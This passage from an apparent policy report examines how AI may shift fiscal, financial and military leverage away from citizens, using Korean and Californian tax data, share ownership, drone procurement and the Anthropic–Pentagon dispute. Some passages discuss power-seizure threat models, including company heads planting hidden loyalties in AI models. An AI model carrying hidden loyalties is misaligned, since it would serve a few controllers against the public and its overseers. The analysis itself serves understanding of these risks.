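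The two companies' own share of revenue is harder to measure because Korean companies pay tax well after they earn the profit, usually in March for the previous year and in August for the first half of the current one. Yonhap's *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix's corporate tax tops $8.1 bil. in H1* (2026) reports that the two paid 11.2 trillion won in corporate tax in the first half of 2026, mostly on their much smaller profits of 2025. *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026) reports that the government collected 274 trillion won from January to July, so the two companies' payments were about 4% of that total.

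The tax on 2026 profits began to arrive in August. The ministry's forecast implies that corporate tax from August to December will be about 47 trillion won higher than in the same months of 2025. If the whole increase came from the two chipmakers, they would pay roughly 59 trillion won in 2026, or 12% of national tax revenue.

Their share should be higher still in 2027. The two companies earned 245 trillion won in the first half of 2026, which leaves 393 trillion of the forecast profit for the second half. Suppose they pay 20% of operating profit in tax. That rate is made up for illustration, and the real one is uncertain because credits for research and domestic investment reduce what they owe, as Kwon (2026) points out on the Korean news site iNews24. They would then pay 79 trillion won in March 2027 on their second-half profit. If they paid another 49 trillion that August, the same amount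 the 20% rate implies for August 2026, their total for 2027 would be 128 trillion. That would be a little over a fifth of revenue if the government collected between 550 and 600 trillion won.

The two companies' share could rise from 4% to more than 20% in about a year and a half, with much of the rise coming from profits they have already made. Anyone watching only tax receipts would be late to notice both when the dependence begins and when it ends.

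Korea gets a fifth of its government revenue from two chipmakers, a large share even beside the 30% or so that Norway gets from oil. As in Norway, this money comes on top of the taxes workers pay. The chipmakers sell equipment to companies that build AI, which has not made Korean workers unnecessary, and they need their own staff badly enough that those workers have fought over bonuses. If AI were displacing workers as a source of revenue, wage taxes would shrink as AI profits grew, but in Korea both are growing.

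### The Future Fund

The Korean government wants to save part of the windfall in a new Future Fund. The fund would receive any domestic tax revenue above what the government would have collected if revenue had grown at its average rate over the past ten years. For example, if revenue started at 400 trillion won and the average growth rate was 5%, the baseline would be 420 trillion. If the government then collected 480 trillion, 60 trillion would go into the fund.

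Jun puts the core of the fund at 162.3 trillion won. The ministry's September forecast was 63 trillion won higher than its April forecast. Adding all of that increase would bring the fund to about 225 trillion won, but in September the government had not decided whether to do so. The government plans to spend the fund on young people, education, regional development and new industries, and to draw on it when tax receipts fall short.

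Drago and Laine would expect a government with this kind of income to lose interest in educating people, so a fund for youth and education is mild evidence against them, if the government spends the money as promised. Who controls the fund matters more. Lee Tae-suk of the Korea Development Institute, a government-funded research body, told a forum that the fund could protect long-term investment from sudden cuts but could also give policymakers too much discretion over the money. Oil income gave many rulers the same discretion. Koreans will keep more say over the windfall if the legislature has to approve withdrawals than if ministers can direct the money themselves.

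### California taxes the people AI makes rich

California's state budget depends on AI mainly through taxes on employees and investors, and relatively little of the money comes from the companies. A May forecast in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), from the state legislature's nonpartisan advisers at the Legislative Analyst's Office, put personal income tax revenue at $146.7 billion for the 2026–27 fiscal year and corporation tax revenue at $45.1 billion.

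Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, which California taxes as wages when employees gain full ownership of them. Chas Alamo, an analyst at the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, estimates that stock pay at twelve large technology companies supplied about 10% of all the state's income tax withholding in 2025, up from a little over 6% three years earlier, according to the nonprofit news site CalMatters. (Withholding is the tax that employers deduct from pay.) The twelve are the five most valuable, Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and Meta, and seven others that had withheld large amounts, though people often attribute the whole share to five firms.

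The share of revenue that comes from wages can hide this dependence, because California counts both an Nvidia engineer's stock pay and a bus driver's salary as wages. If stock pay grew quickly enough, that share could hold steady while the state came to rely on what Alamo calls "a relatively small number of employees". The richest 1% of Californians already pay nearly half of the state's personal income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). A better measure would be the share of income tax paid by people with ordinary earnings.

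In its November outlook, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), California's Legislative Analyst's Office reports that income tax collections grew at twice their historical rate over three fiscal years, mainly because of investment gains and stock pay. It also says the AI boom looks like a speculative bubble. The office projects a $2 billion deficit at the end of 2027–28, in a forecast that already assumes somewhat weaker revenue than recent collections suggest. If share prices crash during 2027, it expects annual deficits of more than $30 billion, which the state's reserves could not cover.

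California's revenue fell sharply after earlier booms. It dropped 18% in 2001–02 after a surge in 2000, 17% in 2008–09 after one in 2006, and 21% in 2022–23 after one in 2021. The state has long depended on rich people's investments, most recently in AI.

Share listings by AI companies have added less to tax revenue than many people hoped. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion (Ruwitch 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). Dobler (2026), in *Anthropic-IPO*, estimates that California will receive about $1 billion in tax as a result, which is half of the projected deficit but less than 1% of a year's income tax. In June, *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc 2026) gave reasons to expect a modest sum. Many employees now owe tax on their shares gradually, as they earn them, instead of all at once when the company lists.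 Some sell shares privately before the listing, and the richest owners can borrow against their shares instead of selling them.

### Ireland has depended on a few firms for longer

Ireland has a longer record of relying on a few companies for tax, although most of its biggest taxpayers are technology and drug companies that were highly profitable before the AI boom. In 2023, ten companies paid 52% of the country's corporation tax, according to the Irish tax authority, and corporation tax made up about 27% of all tax revenue. Those ten companies therefore paid about one euro in seven of all tax revenue, a slightly larger share than Korea's two chipmakers will pay in 2026 on the estimate above.

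Ireland's dispute with the European Commission over Apple suggests how depending on a few firms for revenue can affect a government. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, more than a quarter of the state's tax revenue that year. The Irish government joined Apple in fighting the order, and lost in 2024. Ministers wanted to protect the country's reputation among foreign investors for the sake of jobs as well as taxes, so they may have been serving many of their voters too.

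During the same dispute, Irish voters legalized abortion by referendum, an issue governments had been reluctant to address for decades. Dependence on a few companies seems to have given them influence over tax policy without making the government unresponsive in general. This outcome is milder than the intelligence curse and probably more realistic to look for in Korea by 2030.

### The US federal government has the opposite problem

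The individual income tax supplies about 52% of US federal revenue and the corporate income tax about 6%. Payroll taxes on wages make up most of the rest. If other revenue stayed the same, corporate tax receipts would have to nearly quadruple to reach a fifth of the total. For now, the risk to the federal government is that AI will move income from people, whom the government taxes fairly heavily, to capital, which it taxes lightly.

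The Budget Lab at Yale, a research center, estimated in July 2026 how AI could affect federal revenue. In its rapid-growth scenario, the economy grows 3.3% a year while labor's share of income falls, and federal revenue in 2030 is $216 billion higher than it would otherwise be. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* reports that this gain is 3.3% of revenue and would be about twice as large if labor's share held steady. In a slower scenario, revenue hardly changes. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) notes that the government expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion in 2030, about ten times the gain in the rapid-growth scenario.

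*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) compares four scenarios for the next thirty years with official projections in which federal debt rises from 101% of GDP to 175%. The scenarios differ in how fast productivity grows, how many people lose work and who gets the extra income. The paper assumes that tax law stays the same and doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

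| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39% of GDP |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 49% of GDP |
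| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49% of GDP |

In the last scenario, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth as in the two above it, yet the debt falls by the same amount because of the tax rate on capital income, which Dynan and colleagues set at 15%. They assume that half of the new capital income comes from new investments earning an ordinary return, which is taxed at about 10%. The other half comes from existing assets and unusually high profits. Companies pay 21% on that half, and shareholders then pay about 9% on what is left, for a combined rate of 28%. The two halves average 19%, which they reduce to 15% to allow for evasion. The richest fifth of households pay 25.9% on their income as a whole. If the extra income in this scenario went partly to those households' labor and was taxed at that higher rate, debt would fall by 94% of GDP.

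The second scenario reduces debt more than the first because the federal government taxes rich households at higher rates. Rising inequality would therefore increase federal revenue but make it depend more on those households, as California's already does. But extra revenue plays a small part in these results. In the first scenario, it accounts for only 2 of the 39 points, and most of the improvement comes from assuming government spending grows more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt Congress would let that happen, since it has usually kept such spending roughly in line with GDP.

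Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, simulate cases in which AI displaces 10% of workers or all of them. They find that federal revenue is highly vulnerable, especially to the loss of well-paid jobs, and that taxes on AI profits would not make up the difference unless Congress raised corporate tax rates substantially. By contrast, ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only after a large and lasting fall in labor's share, which it considers very unlikely because displaced workers find other jobs. ITIF may be right until 2030, but labor's share has already been falling for 25 years, so a lasting fall is plausible, though its eventual size is uncertain.

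### Taxing AI or owning part of it

Several economists have proposed taxing AI itself, for example through taxes on computing power, the data that digital companies collect, or each use of an AI system. Dynan and colleagues point out that officials would first have to decide what counts as an AI company, or how much of an ordinary company's profit comes from AI. Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, argues against designing taxes around the most extreme forecasts. The progressive Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP, 2026) doesn't endorse a single AI tax either, but suggests higher taxes on wealthy investors and large corporations.

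Taxes on profits might raise little even if AI companies grew enormous. A framework published by Brookings describes a hypothetical future in which AI systems run companies and reinvest most of what they earn in data centers and power plants, leaving little taxable profit. A government could then lose revenue from wage taxes without gaining revenue from AI to replace it.

Governments can also own shares. The US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, in return for grants it had already promised the company. Taiwan's state development fund has long held about 6% of TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Neither holding brings in much money compared with taxes, but owning part of a company gives a government another reason to want it to prosper.

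Some good arguments support much larger public stakes. Companies work hard to reduce their taxes so that shareholders receive more, and a government that owns shares benefits from that effort too. Politicians would also find it harder to give away a public stake than to cut a tax rate, which matters if AI gives the owners of capital more political influence.

Who controls the proceeds probably matters more for citizens' leverage than the choice between taxing AI companies and owning them. A state fund would make the government's income depend more on AI companies, which is the danger described in the displacement account. Dynan and colleagues also discuss giving each citizen an account of shares. People who could sell those shares or draw on them without official permission would have money that the government couldn't easily withhold. If the accounts were only claims on a state fund, with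 payouts that officials controlled, people would depend on the government about as much as they would under a basic income.

### Have these governments become less responsive?

California provides the best evidence so far, and most of it suggests that citizens are not losing leverage. In November 2026 voters made permanent an income tax of 10% to 12% on top earners, according to *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026). The governor, Gavin Newsom, had also used AI revenue to delay large cuts to health care, especially for undocumented immigrants. The delay was generous, but it is weak evidence of leverage, because undocumented immigrants cannot vote and have little power over the state.

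There are hints that dependence gives the industry a stronger argument against regulation and taxes. An economist at Chamber of Progress, which technology companies fund, told CalMatters that California's safety net "depends on a healthy tech industry", and other supporters of the industry use the same reasoning to oppose heavy regulation. Newsom opposed a proposed tax on billionaires' wealth because he thought it would drive entrepreneurs out of the state, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*. But rich people threatened to leave high-tax states long before AI, and CalMatters says California has done more than any other state to try to regulate the technology.

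Local governments may show the effect sooner, because one industry can dominate a county's tax base. Loudoun County, Virginia, reduced residents' tax burdens in 2025, partly because of property taxes on its data centers, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). According to the theory of tax bargaining, residents who pay less tax have less to withhold from the government. But they can still vote out the county's leaders, and most voters want tax cuts.

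It is too early to tell whether Korea's windfall will change how the government treats its citizens. Most of the tax on 2026 profits won't reach the treasury until 2027, so any change before then would need another explanation.

The displacement account would look stronger by 2030 if the two chipmakers still paid a fifth of Korea's national taxes after a slump in the chip market, and if inflation-adjusted tax revenue from ordinary wages had fallen. The political part of the account would still need separate evidence, ideally from comparing governments that have large AI revenues with similar ones that don't.

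The next chip slump will be a good test. Korea's corporate tax revenue fell by 40% between 2022 and 2024, and a similar fall from the level forecast for 2027 would cost the government about 86 trillion won a year. Ministers could then ask workers and consumers to pay more tax, which would give them something to bargain with. If ministers instead protected the chipmakers' tax credits, cut services that most voters wanted to keep and lost no support at the next election, that would be the first good example of the displacement account in a rich democracy.

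## Who owns the shares of AI-linked companies

If AI moves income from workers to shareholders, workers who own shares might get part of it back, and shares usually carry votes as well. How far this protects ordinary people depends on how much of the stock market a few companies make up and how widely the market is owned. A few AI-linked companies make up a large part of the American market, and that part has grown quickly during the AI boom. A small part of the population owns most of the market, which was already true before the boom and has changed much less.

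### Half of the stock market

In October 2026, 41 AI-linked companies made up 48.68% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) took the list from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan: 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft alone made up more than 21% of the index, according to Prior (2026) in the *Foreign Policy Journal*.

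At the height of the dot-com boom in March 2000, technology companies made up about a third of the index. The three largest companies, Microsoft, Cisco and General Electric, made up about 13%. Bianco compares today's AI companies with earlier booms and finds that only nineteenth-century railroads took up more of the market. The comparison is a little unfair, because Bianco took a Bank of America chart and replaced its narrower list of today's AI companies with the broad list of 41, which includes utilities. But the three largest companies' share of the index doesn't depend on which companies count as AI companies, and it has also grown by more than half since 2000.

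Market weight is not a reliable measure of lost leverage. Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, and a very profitable company can still depend heavily on its workers. Railroads made up more than half of the American stock market in 1900, yet their workers had unusual power because a strike could stop most of the economy. In 1916 Congress gave railroad workers an eight-hour day to avert a strike.

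### Who owns the market

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve estimates how much stock each wealth group holds. The table gives its estimates for the second quarter of 2026, as reported in *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026) and *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026).

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds |
|---|---|
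| Richest 1% | 50.9% |
| Next 9% | about 37% |
| Next 40% | 11% |
| Poorer half | 0.6% |

The richest 1% held nearly $33 trillion, or roughly $24 million per household. The average household in the poorer half held about $6,000.

These figures leave out pensions and retirement accounts, where many middle-income Americans keep most of their shares. Including retirement accounts lowers the richest tenth's share from 88% to about 82%, according to a calculation Liverance reports from the Fed's 2025 survey of family finances. The economist Edward Wolff, who also counted retirement accounts, put that share at 77% in 2001 and 84% in 2016. The methods may differ slightly, but these estimates show no sign that the AI boom has made share ownership more concentrated.

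Household wealth has become more concentrated because rising share prices benefit people who already own shares. The richest 1% now hold 32.5% of U.S. household wealth, the most since the Fed's records began in 1989, while the poorer half hold 2.3% (Beren 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*).

Owning some stock is common, but most owners hold very little. Axios' *The rich now own a record share of stocks* (2024) reports that 58% of households owned stock, a record at the time, and Gallup found in 2025 that 62% of adults did. Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (2026) reports that only 19% of families held shares directly in 2025, and that the typical holding among them was $30,000.

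### What a share lets its owner do

Shareholders can vote on who runs a company. In 2021 a small investment firm called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of ExxonMobil, won three seats on the company's board against management's wishes. Large pension and index funds voted for the firm's candidates.

That leverage belonged to the fund managers, not to the people whose savings they managed. Someone with an S&P 500 fund in a retirement account owns a sliver of Nvidia, but the fund's manager normally casts the votes. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. These managers have begun to let some savers choose between voting policies. But managers have a legal duty to serve savers' financial interests, so they would usually have reason to support replacing workers with AI if that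 raised profits, even if many of their savers were those workers.

At some companies, even the largest funds can't win a vote. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 61% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Proposals to change to one vote per share have repeatedly failed despite support from other shareholders.

Small investors also can't easily buy into private companies. American rules generally reserve such shares for people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have at least $1 million, not counting their home. While OpenAI and Anthropic were private, most of the gains in their value therefore went to employees, investment funds and large technology companies.

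### What the 2026 listings changed

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 gave the public a claim on the company's profits but very little say in how it is run. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
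| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | Almost none |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote fills three of Anthropic's seven board seats, and the co-founders hold enough of that vote to choose all three directors even if every other shareholder opposes them. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects the other four directors, and the existing trustees choose new trustees. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both without general voting rights. Their contracts with Anthropic give them other ways to protect their interests.

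The trust is a check on the co-founders, though ordinary investors do not control it. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the co-founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. The need for their support gives employees some leverage. If AI took over most of the company's work, fewer people would presumably hold that leverage.

SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares the same year. Before the listing, Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX and held about 79% of the votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with Musk's and Zuckerberg's, although neither man has to share control with anything like Anthropic's trust.

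OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 but had not decided when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint the board and owned about 26% of the business, while Microsoft owned about 27%. Unless a listing changes that arrangement, people who buy OpenAI's shares will not choose its directors.

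This matters to the seizure account because Forethought considers the head of a leading AI company well placed to plant hidden loyalties in its models. Shareholders who can't dismiss that person have little power to stop it. But founders kept control of technology companies long before AI, and they can reasonably argue that ordinary shareholders might press a company to release a profitable model that its founders or trustees considered unsafe.

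### Could shares replace wages?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that AI would shift power from labor to capital and that everyone should therefore own capital. Altman proposed an annual 2.5% tax on the value of large companies, paid in shares, with the proceeds going to every adult.

American households' stock holdings rose by $10.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, which Liverance puts at 45% of a year's disposable income. An equal split would have given each household about $79,000, but if the gain followed existing ownership, the average household in the poorer half gained about $1,000.

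Few families could live on the shares they have now. A common rule of thumb is that retired people can spend about 4% of their savings each year without running out. At that rate, a $30,000 holding would provide $1,200 a year, and $1 million would provide $40,000. Only 21.5% of families have a net worth of at least $1 million, even counting their homes.

The federal government now puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. If that grew by 7% a year after inflation, it would be worth about $3,400 on the child's eighteenth birthday, enough to provide an income of roughly $135 a year. Families can add their own money, but those with the most to add mostly own shares already.

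Young workers tend to have much less wealth than older people, so shares offer them little protection. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the youngest families became poorer between 2022 and 2025, while stock gains made the oldest the richest. If young workers are the first to lose jobs to AI, as the payroll evidence suggests, shares will at first mostly protect people who have already stopped working.

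Large transfers of shares could fix the unequal distribution of ownership, but they wouldn't give shareholders the leverage workers have when they strike and withhold labor their employer needs. When a shareholder sells, somebody else buys the shares and the data centers keep running. Mass selling could make it harder for a company to raise money, which would be a problem for Anthropic, with commitments of roughly $900 billion, mostly for computing. But only people who own a lot of stock can sell enough to have this effect.

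Shares give workers some leverage indirectly, because a worker with savings can stay on strike longer or turn down a bad job. This helps only while employers need the work. Once employers no longer need it, shareholders would depend on courts and elections to protect their income from a government or controlling founder that wanted to take it. Broad ownership might strengthen those institutions by giving more voters something to defend, but it might also turn many voters against any regulation that lowered AI companies' profits.

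Broad share ownership could replace much of the income people get from work, which would be far better than poverty, but it would not replace the leverage they have from being able to stop working.

### What a crash would change

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that companies were financing AI in an "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" way, which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Zinner's example of this circularity is Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it financing to help pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. If Anthropic's revenue disappointed investors, Broadcom could lose as supplier, lender and shareholder at once.

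Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies have more than $4 trillion in debts and other commitments. Shortly before the Bank's warning, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in market value in a single week, though prices then partly recovered. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that current share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI-related firms.

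If the 41 companies on Bianco's list lost half their value and the rest of the S&P 500 stayed the same, their weight in the index would drop from 49% to 32%, about the weight technology companies had in March 2000. The richest 1% would probably hold a smaller share of all wealth, since they own so much of the stock. Their share of the stock itself would change much less, because smaller shareholders would lose money too.

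A crash in AI share prices would not give workers back any leverage, because a system that can do an accountant's work can still do it after its maker's share price has halved. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value after the dot-com boom, but online shopping kept growing. A crash could even weaken workers if it caused a recession, which is when Drago and Laine expect firms to lay off the people they no longer need. It would also shrink retirement savings, leaving more people unable to refuse a job. The main exception is that a crash might leave AI companies without the money to build new data centers, which would slow displacement and give workers more time.

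### A sign that fits every account

The displacement account predicts high concentration, since the owners of AI should gain as workers lose. The continuity account also predicts it, because railroads and the internet produced similar booms and profits were growing at labor's expense long before AI. According to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers*, corporate profits rose from 7.2% of national income in 1980 to 11.7% recently. The seizure account requires a few people to control the strongest AI, which they could do with or without a high share price. The likelihood ratio between any two accounts is therefore close to 1 for both market weights and household ownership.

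The incomes of families with few shares would be more informative. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that the median family's income rose 7% after inflation between the two surveys, while average income fell 6% because families at the top earned less. Each survey measures the previous year's income, so ordinary families were not yet losing income as of 2024. The Fed runs the survey every three years and should publish the 2028 results in late 2029. If the results show that families with little stock have lost income while families with a lot of it have gained, and share prices alone don't explain the difference, that would favor the displacement account.

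As signs of a seizure of power, changes in voting rights deserve more attention than changes in share prices. If Anthropic's co-founders took over the trust's board seats, or a single executive took over the OpenAI foundation's power to appoint directors, one of the few formal checks on the head of an AI company would be gone, regardless of share prices.

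## Are armed forces buying machines that replace soldiers?

Armed forces are buying far more drones than they did five years ago, but people still operate, repair and supply nearly all of them. The United States also authorized more troops for 2026 than for 2025. For the seizure account, the number of drones matters less than the number of people a ruler would still need in order to use force at home. In two recent crises, some of those people refused, with large consequences.

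### Refusals in Seoul and Antananarivo

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, which had the power to end it. Helicopters carrying special forces arrived about 40 minutes late because the officers controlling the capital's airspace didn't know the flight's purpose and repeatedly refused it entry. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber and that he didn't carry out the order. Yoon denies giving it. A colonel in the capital's defense command, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he received a similar order and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Meanwhile, 190 lawmakers got into the building, some of them over the fence, and voted unanimously to end martial law, which Yoon lifted before dawn.

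When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it gave part of the credit to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duties passively. Very few soldiers openly defied orders. Most were slow to carry them out, which was enough because the assembly needed only a couple of hours to vote. The same reluctance would have achieved much less in a country whose parliament could not meet or whose president could ignore its vote.

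In Madagascar soldiers refused openly, and their refusal brought down the government. Protests over water and power cuts began in September 2025. On October 11, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and supplies, urged the security forces not to shoot protesters and then joined the crowds in the capital, Antananarivo. Other forces soon stopped defending President Andry Rajoelina, much as Singh's theory of coups would predict, and he left the country. On October 14 parliament voted to impeach him, and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power. The protesters did not choose the successor to the president they had forced out. CAPSAT had also helped put Rajoelina in office in 2009.

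Replacing riflemen with robots would not have removed all of these obstacles. The people who mattered in Seoul included airspace controllers and a colonel directing traffic at a bridge, and CAPSAT was mainly a support unit. A ruler who wanted to be safe from refusals would also have to automate the offices, depots and radio rooms that support the weapons, or staff them with loyalists.

### What the budgets show

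The Pentagon's budget request for the 2026 fiscal year was the first to list autonomy separately. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy, including $9.4 billion for aircraft, out of a total defense request of about $1 trillion. For 2027 it asked for about $54 billion for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from a budget of roughly $225 million the year before. Nearly all of the $54 billion depended on Congress passing a special budget bill on top of ordinary defense spending.

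The two requests cover different sets of programs, so they don't show that spending on autonomy quadrupled. The amount Congress enacted is even harder to determine, because Congress pays for drones through many separate Army, Navy and Air Force programs, and its spending laws give no total for autonomy. Anyone tracking this number to 2030 will need to add up the same list of programs each year.

China publishes one figure for all defense spending and none for drones, so comparing its spending on drones and soldiers would be guesswork. It cut its armed forces by 300,000, to about 2 million, but it announced that cut in 2015, too early for autonomous weapons to explain it.

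Ukraine is the most useful comparison because it has used drones on a scale no other country had tried. Its defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, three times as many as the year before. Yet Ukraine has been severely short of soldiers throughout, and in 2024 it lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25. In July 2025 one of its brigades said it had used only flying drones and ground robots to capture Russian troops, but people controlled all of those machines remotely. Drones have let Ukraine hold its lines with fewer soldiers than it would otherwise need, but it still needs soldiers.

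Any government that watched the war in Ukraine would want more drones, whatever it intended at home, so even an enormous drone budget is almost no evidence that citizens are losing leverage (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

Remotely operated weapons could reduce citizens' leverage without replacing any soldiers. The soldiers in Seoul stood face to face with lawmakers' aides and ordinary people who argued with them and blocked their way. A drone operator at a distant base can still refuse an order, but a crowd can't reach the operator to ask them to refuse.

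### Counting people instead of machines

Unmanned weapons can need many people. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people. Its vice chief of staff, Philip Breedlove, said the Air Force's biggest manning problem was "manning our unmanned platforms". Small drones need far fewer people, but someone still has to charge, transport, repair and fly them.

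A better measure is how many people an army needs to do a given job. In an invented example, clearing a city square takes either 500 soldiers or 500 robots and 50 people to maintain them.

| | Operators | Maintainers | People who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers only | – | – | 500 |
| One operator for 5 robots | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| One operator for 100 robots | 5 | 50 | 55 |

The army buys 500 robots in both of the lower rows. The rows differ in how many robots each operator can handle, which doesn't appear in procurement budgets. In the last row, almost everyone who could refuse is a mechanic or a supply clerk. Commanders could also refuse, but there would probably be few of them.

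Congress authorized 1,302,800 active-duty troops for 2026, about 26,000 more than for 2025, and the Army met its 2025 goal of 61,000 recruits four months early. If the United States were replacing soldiers with machines, troop numbers should eventually fall, so the increase is mild evidence against replacement so far. The evidence is mild because an army can add machines and people at the same time, and because generals plan troop numbers years ahead.

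Troop numbers can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The Army missed its 2022 recruiting goal by about 15,000 because too few people wanted to join. Lowered recruiting goals would be much better evidence of replacement than missed ones, if the Pentagon still expected its forces to do as much as before.

The share of weapons that choose their own targets would be even more revealing, but no major military publishes it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not widely. Many Ukrainian drones steer themselves over the last few hundred meters, when jamming cuts the radio link, but only after a pilot has picked the target. These shouldn't count as choosing their own targets, because the pilot could still have refused.

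### One headquarters for autonomous weapons

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the drone programs scattered across the American armed forces. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). The Army is creating its own command for autonomous systems, and Hegseth has said every service will have a component command for them.

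*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets the timetable for the command. A four-star officer would lead it, and it should begin operating by October 1, 2027. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7. The services were to receive directions on career fields for robotics by December 4, which suggests the Pentagon expects to need many specialists to run these machines.

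For the seizure account, it matters a great deal whether the command will mostly buy equipment and train people or will also give orders in the field. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over money and equipment that the Army or Navy normally holds. Special Operations Command has had such powers for decades without raising serious fears that it might take over the country. The risk would be greater if one headquarters could both direct most of the armed machines and change their software, because one group could then change who controls the machines.

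Creating the command requires a law, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This may only reflect impatience with a slow legislature, but it makes 2027 an early test of how much say Congress keeps. A law that required regular reports to Congress and separated purchasing from operations would make misuse harder. If the command began work on delegated powers alone, lawmakers would have had much less say over how the country organizes its autonomous weapons.

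### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A ruler who replaces soldiers with AI depends on whoever supplies the AI. In early 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, refused the Pentagon's terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

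On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage restrictions. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

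The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied in February that it wanted to do what Anthropic feared. He said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The Pentagon also had a respectable argument that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how the armed forces fight. The seizure account also warns about AI companies with too much power over the military, so someone worried about a coup could reasonably sympathize with either side.

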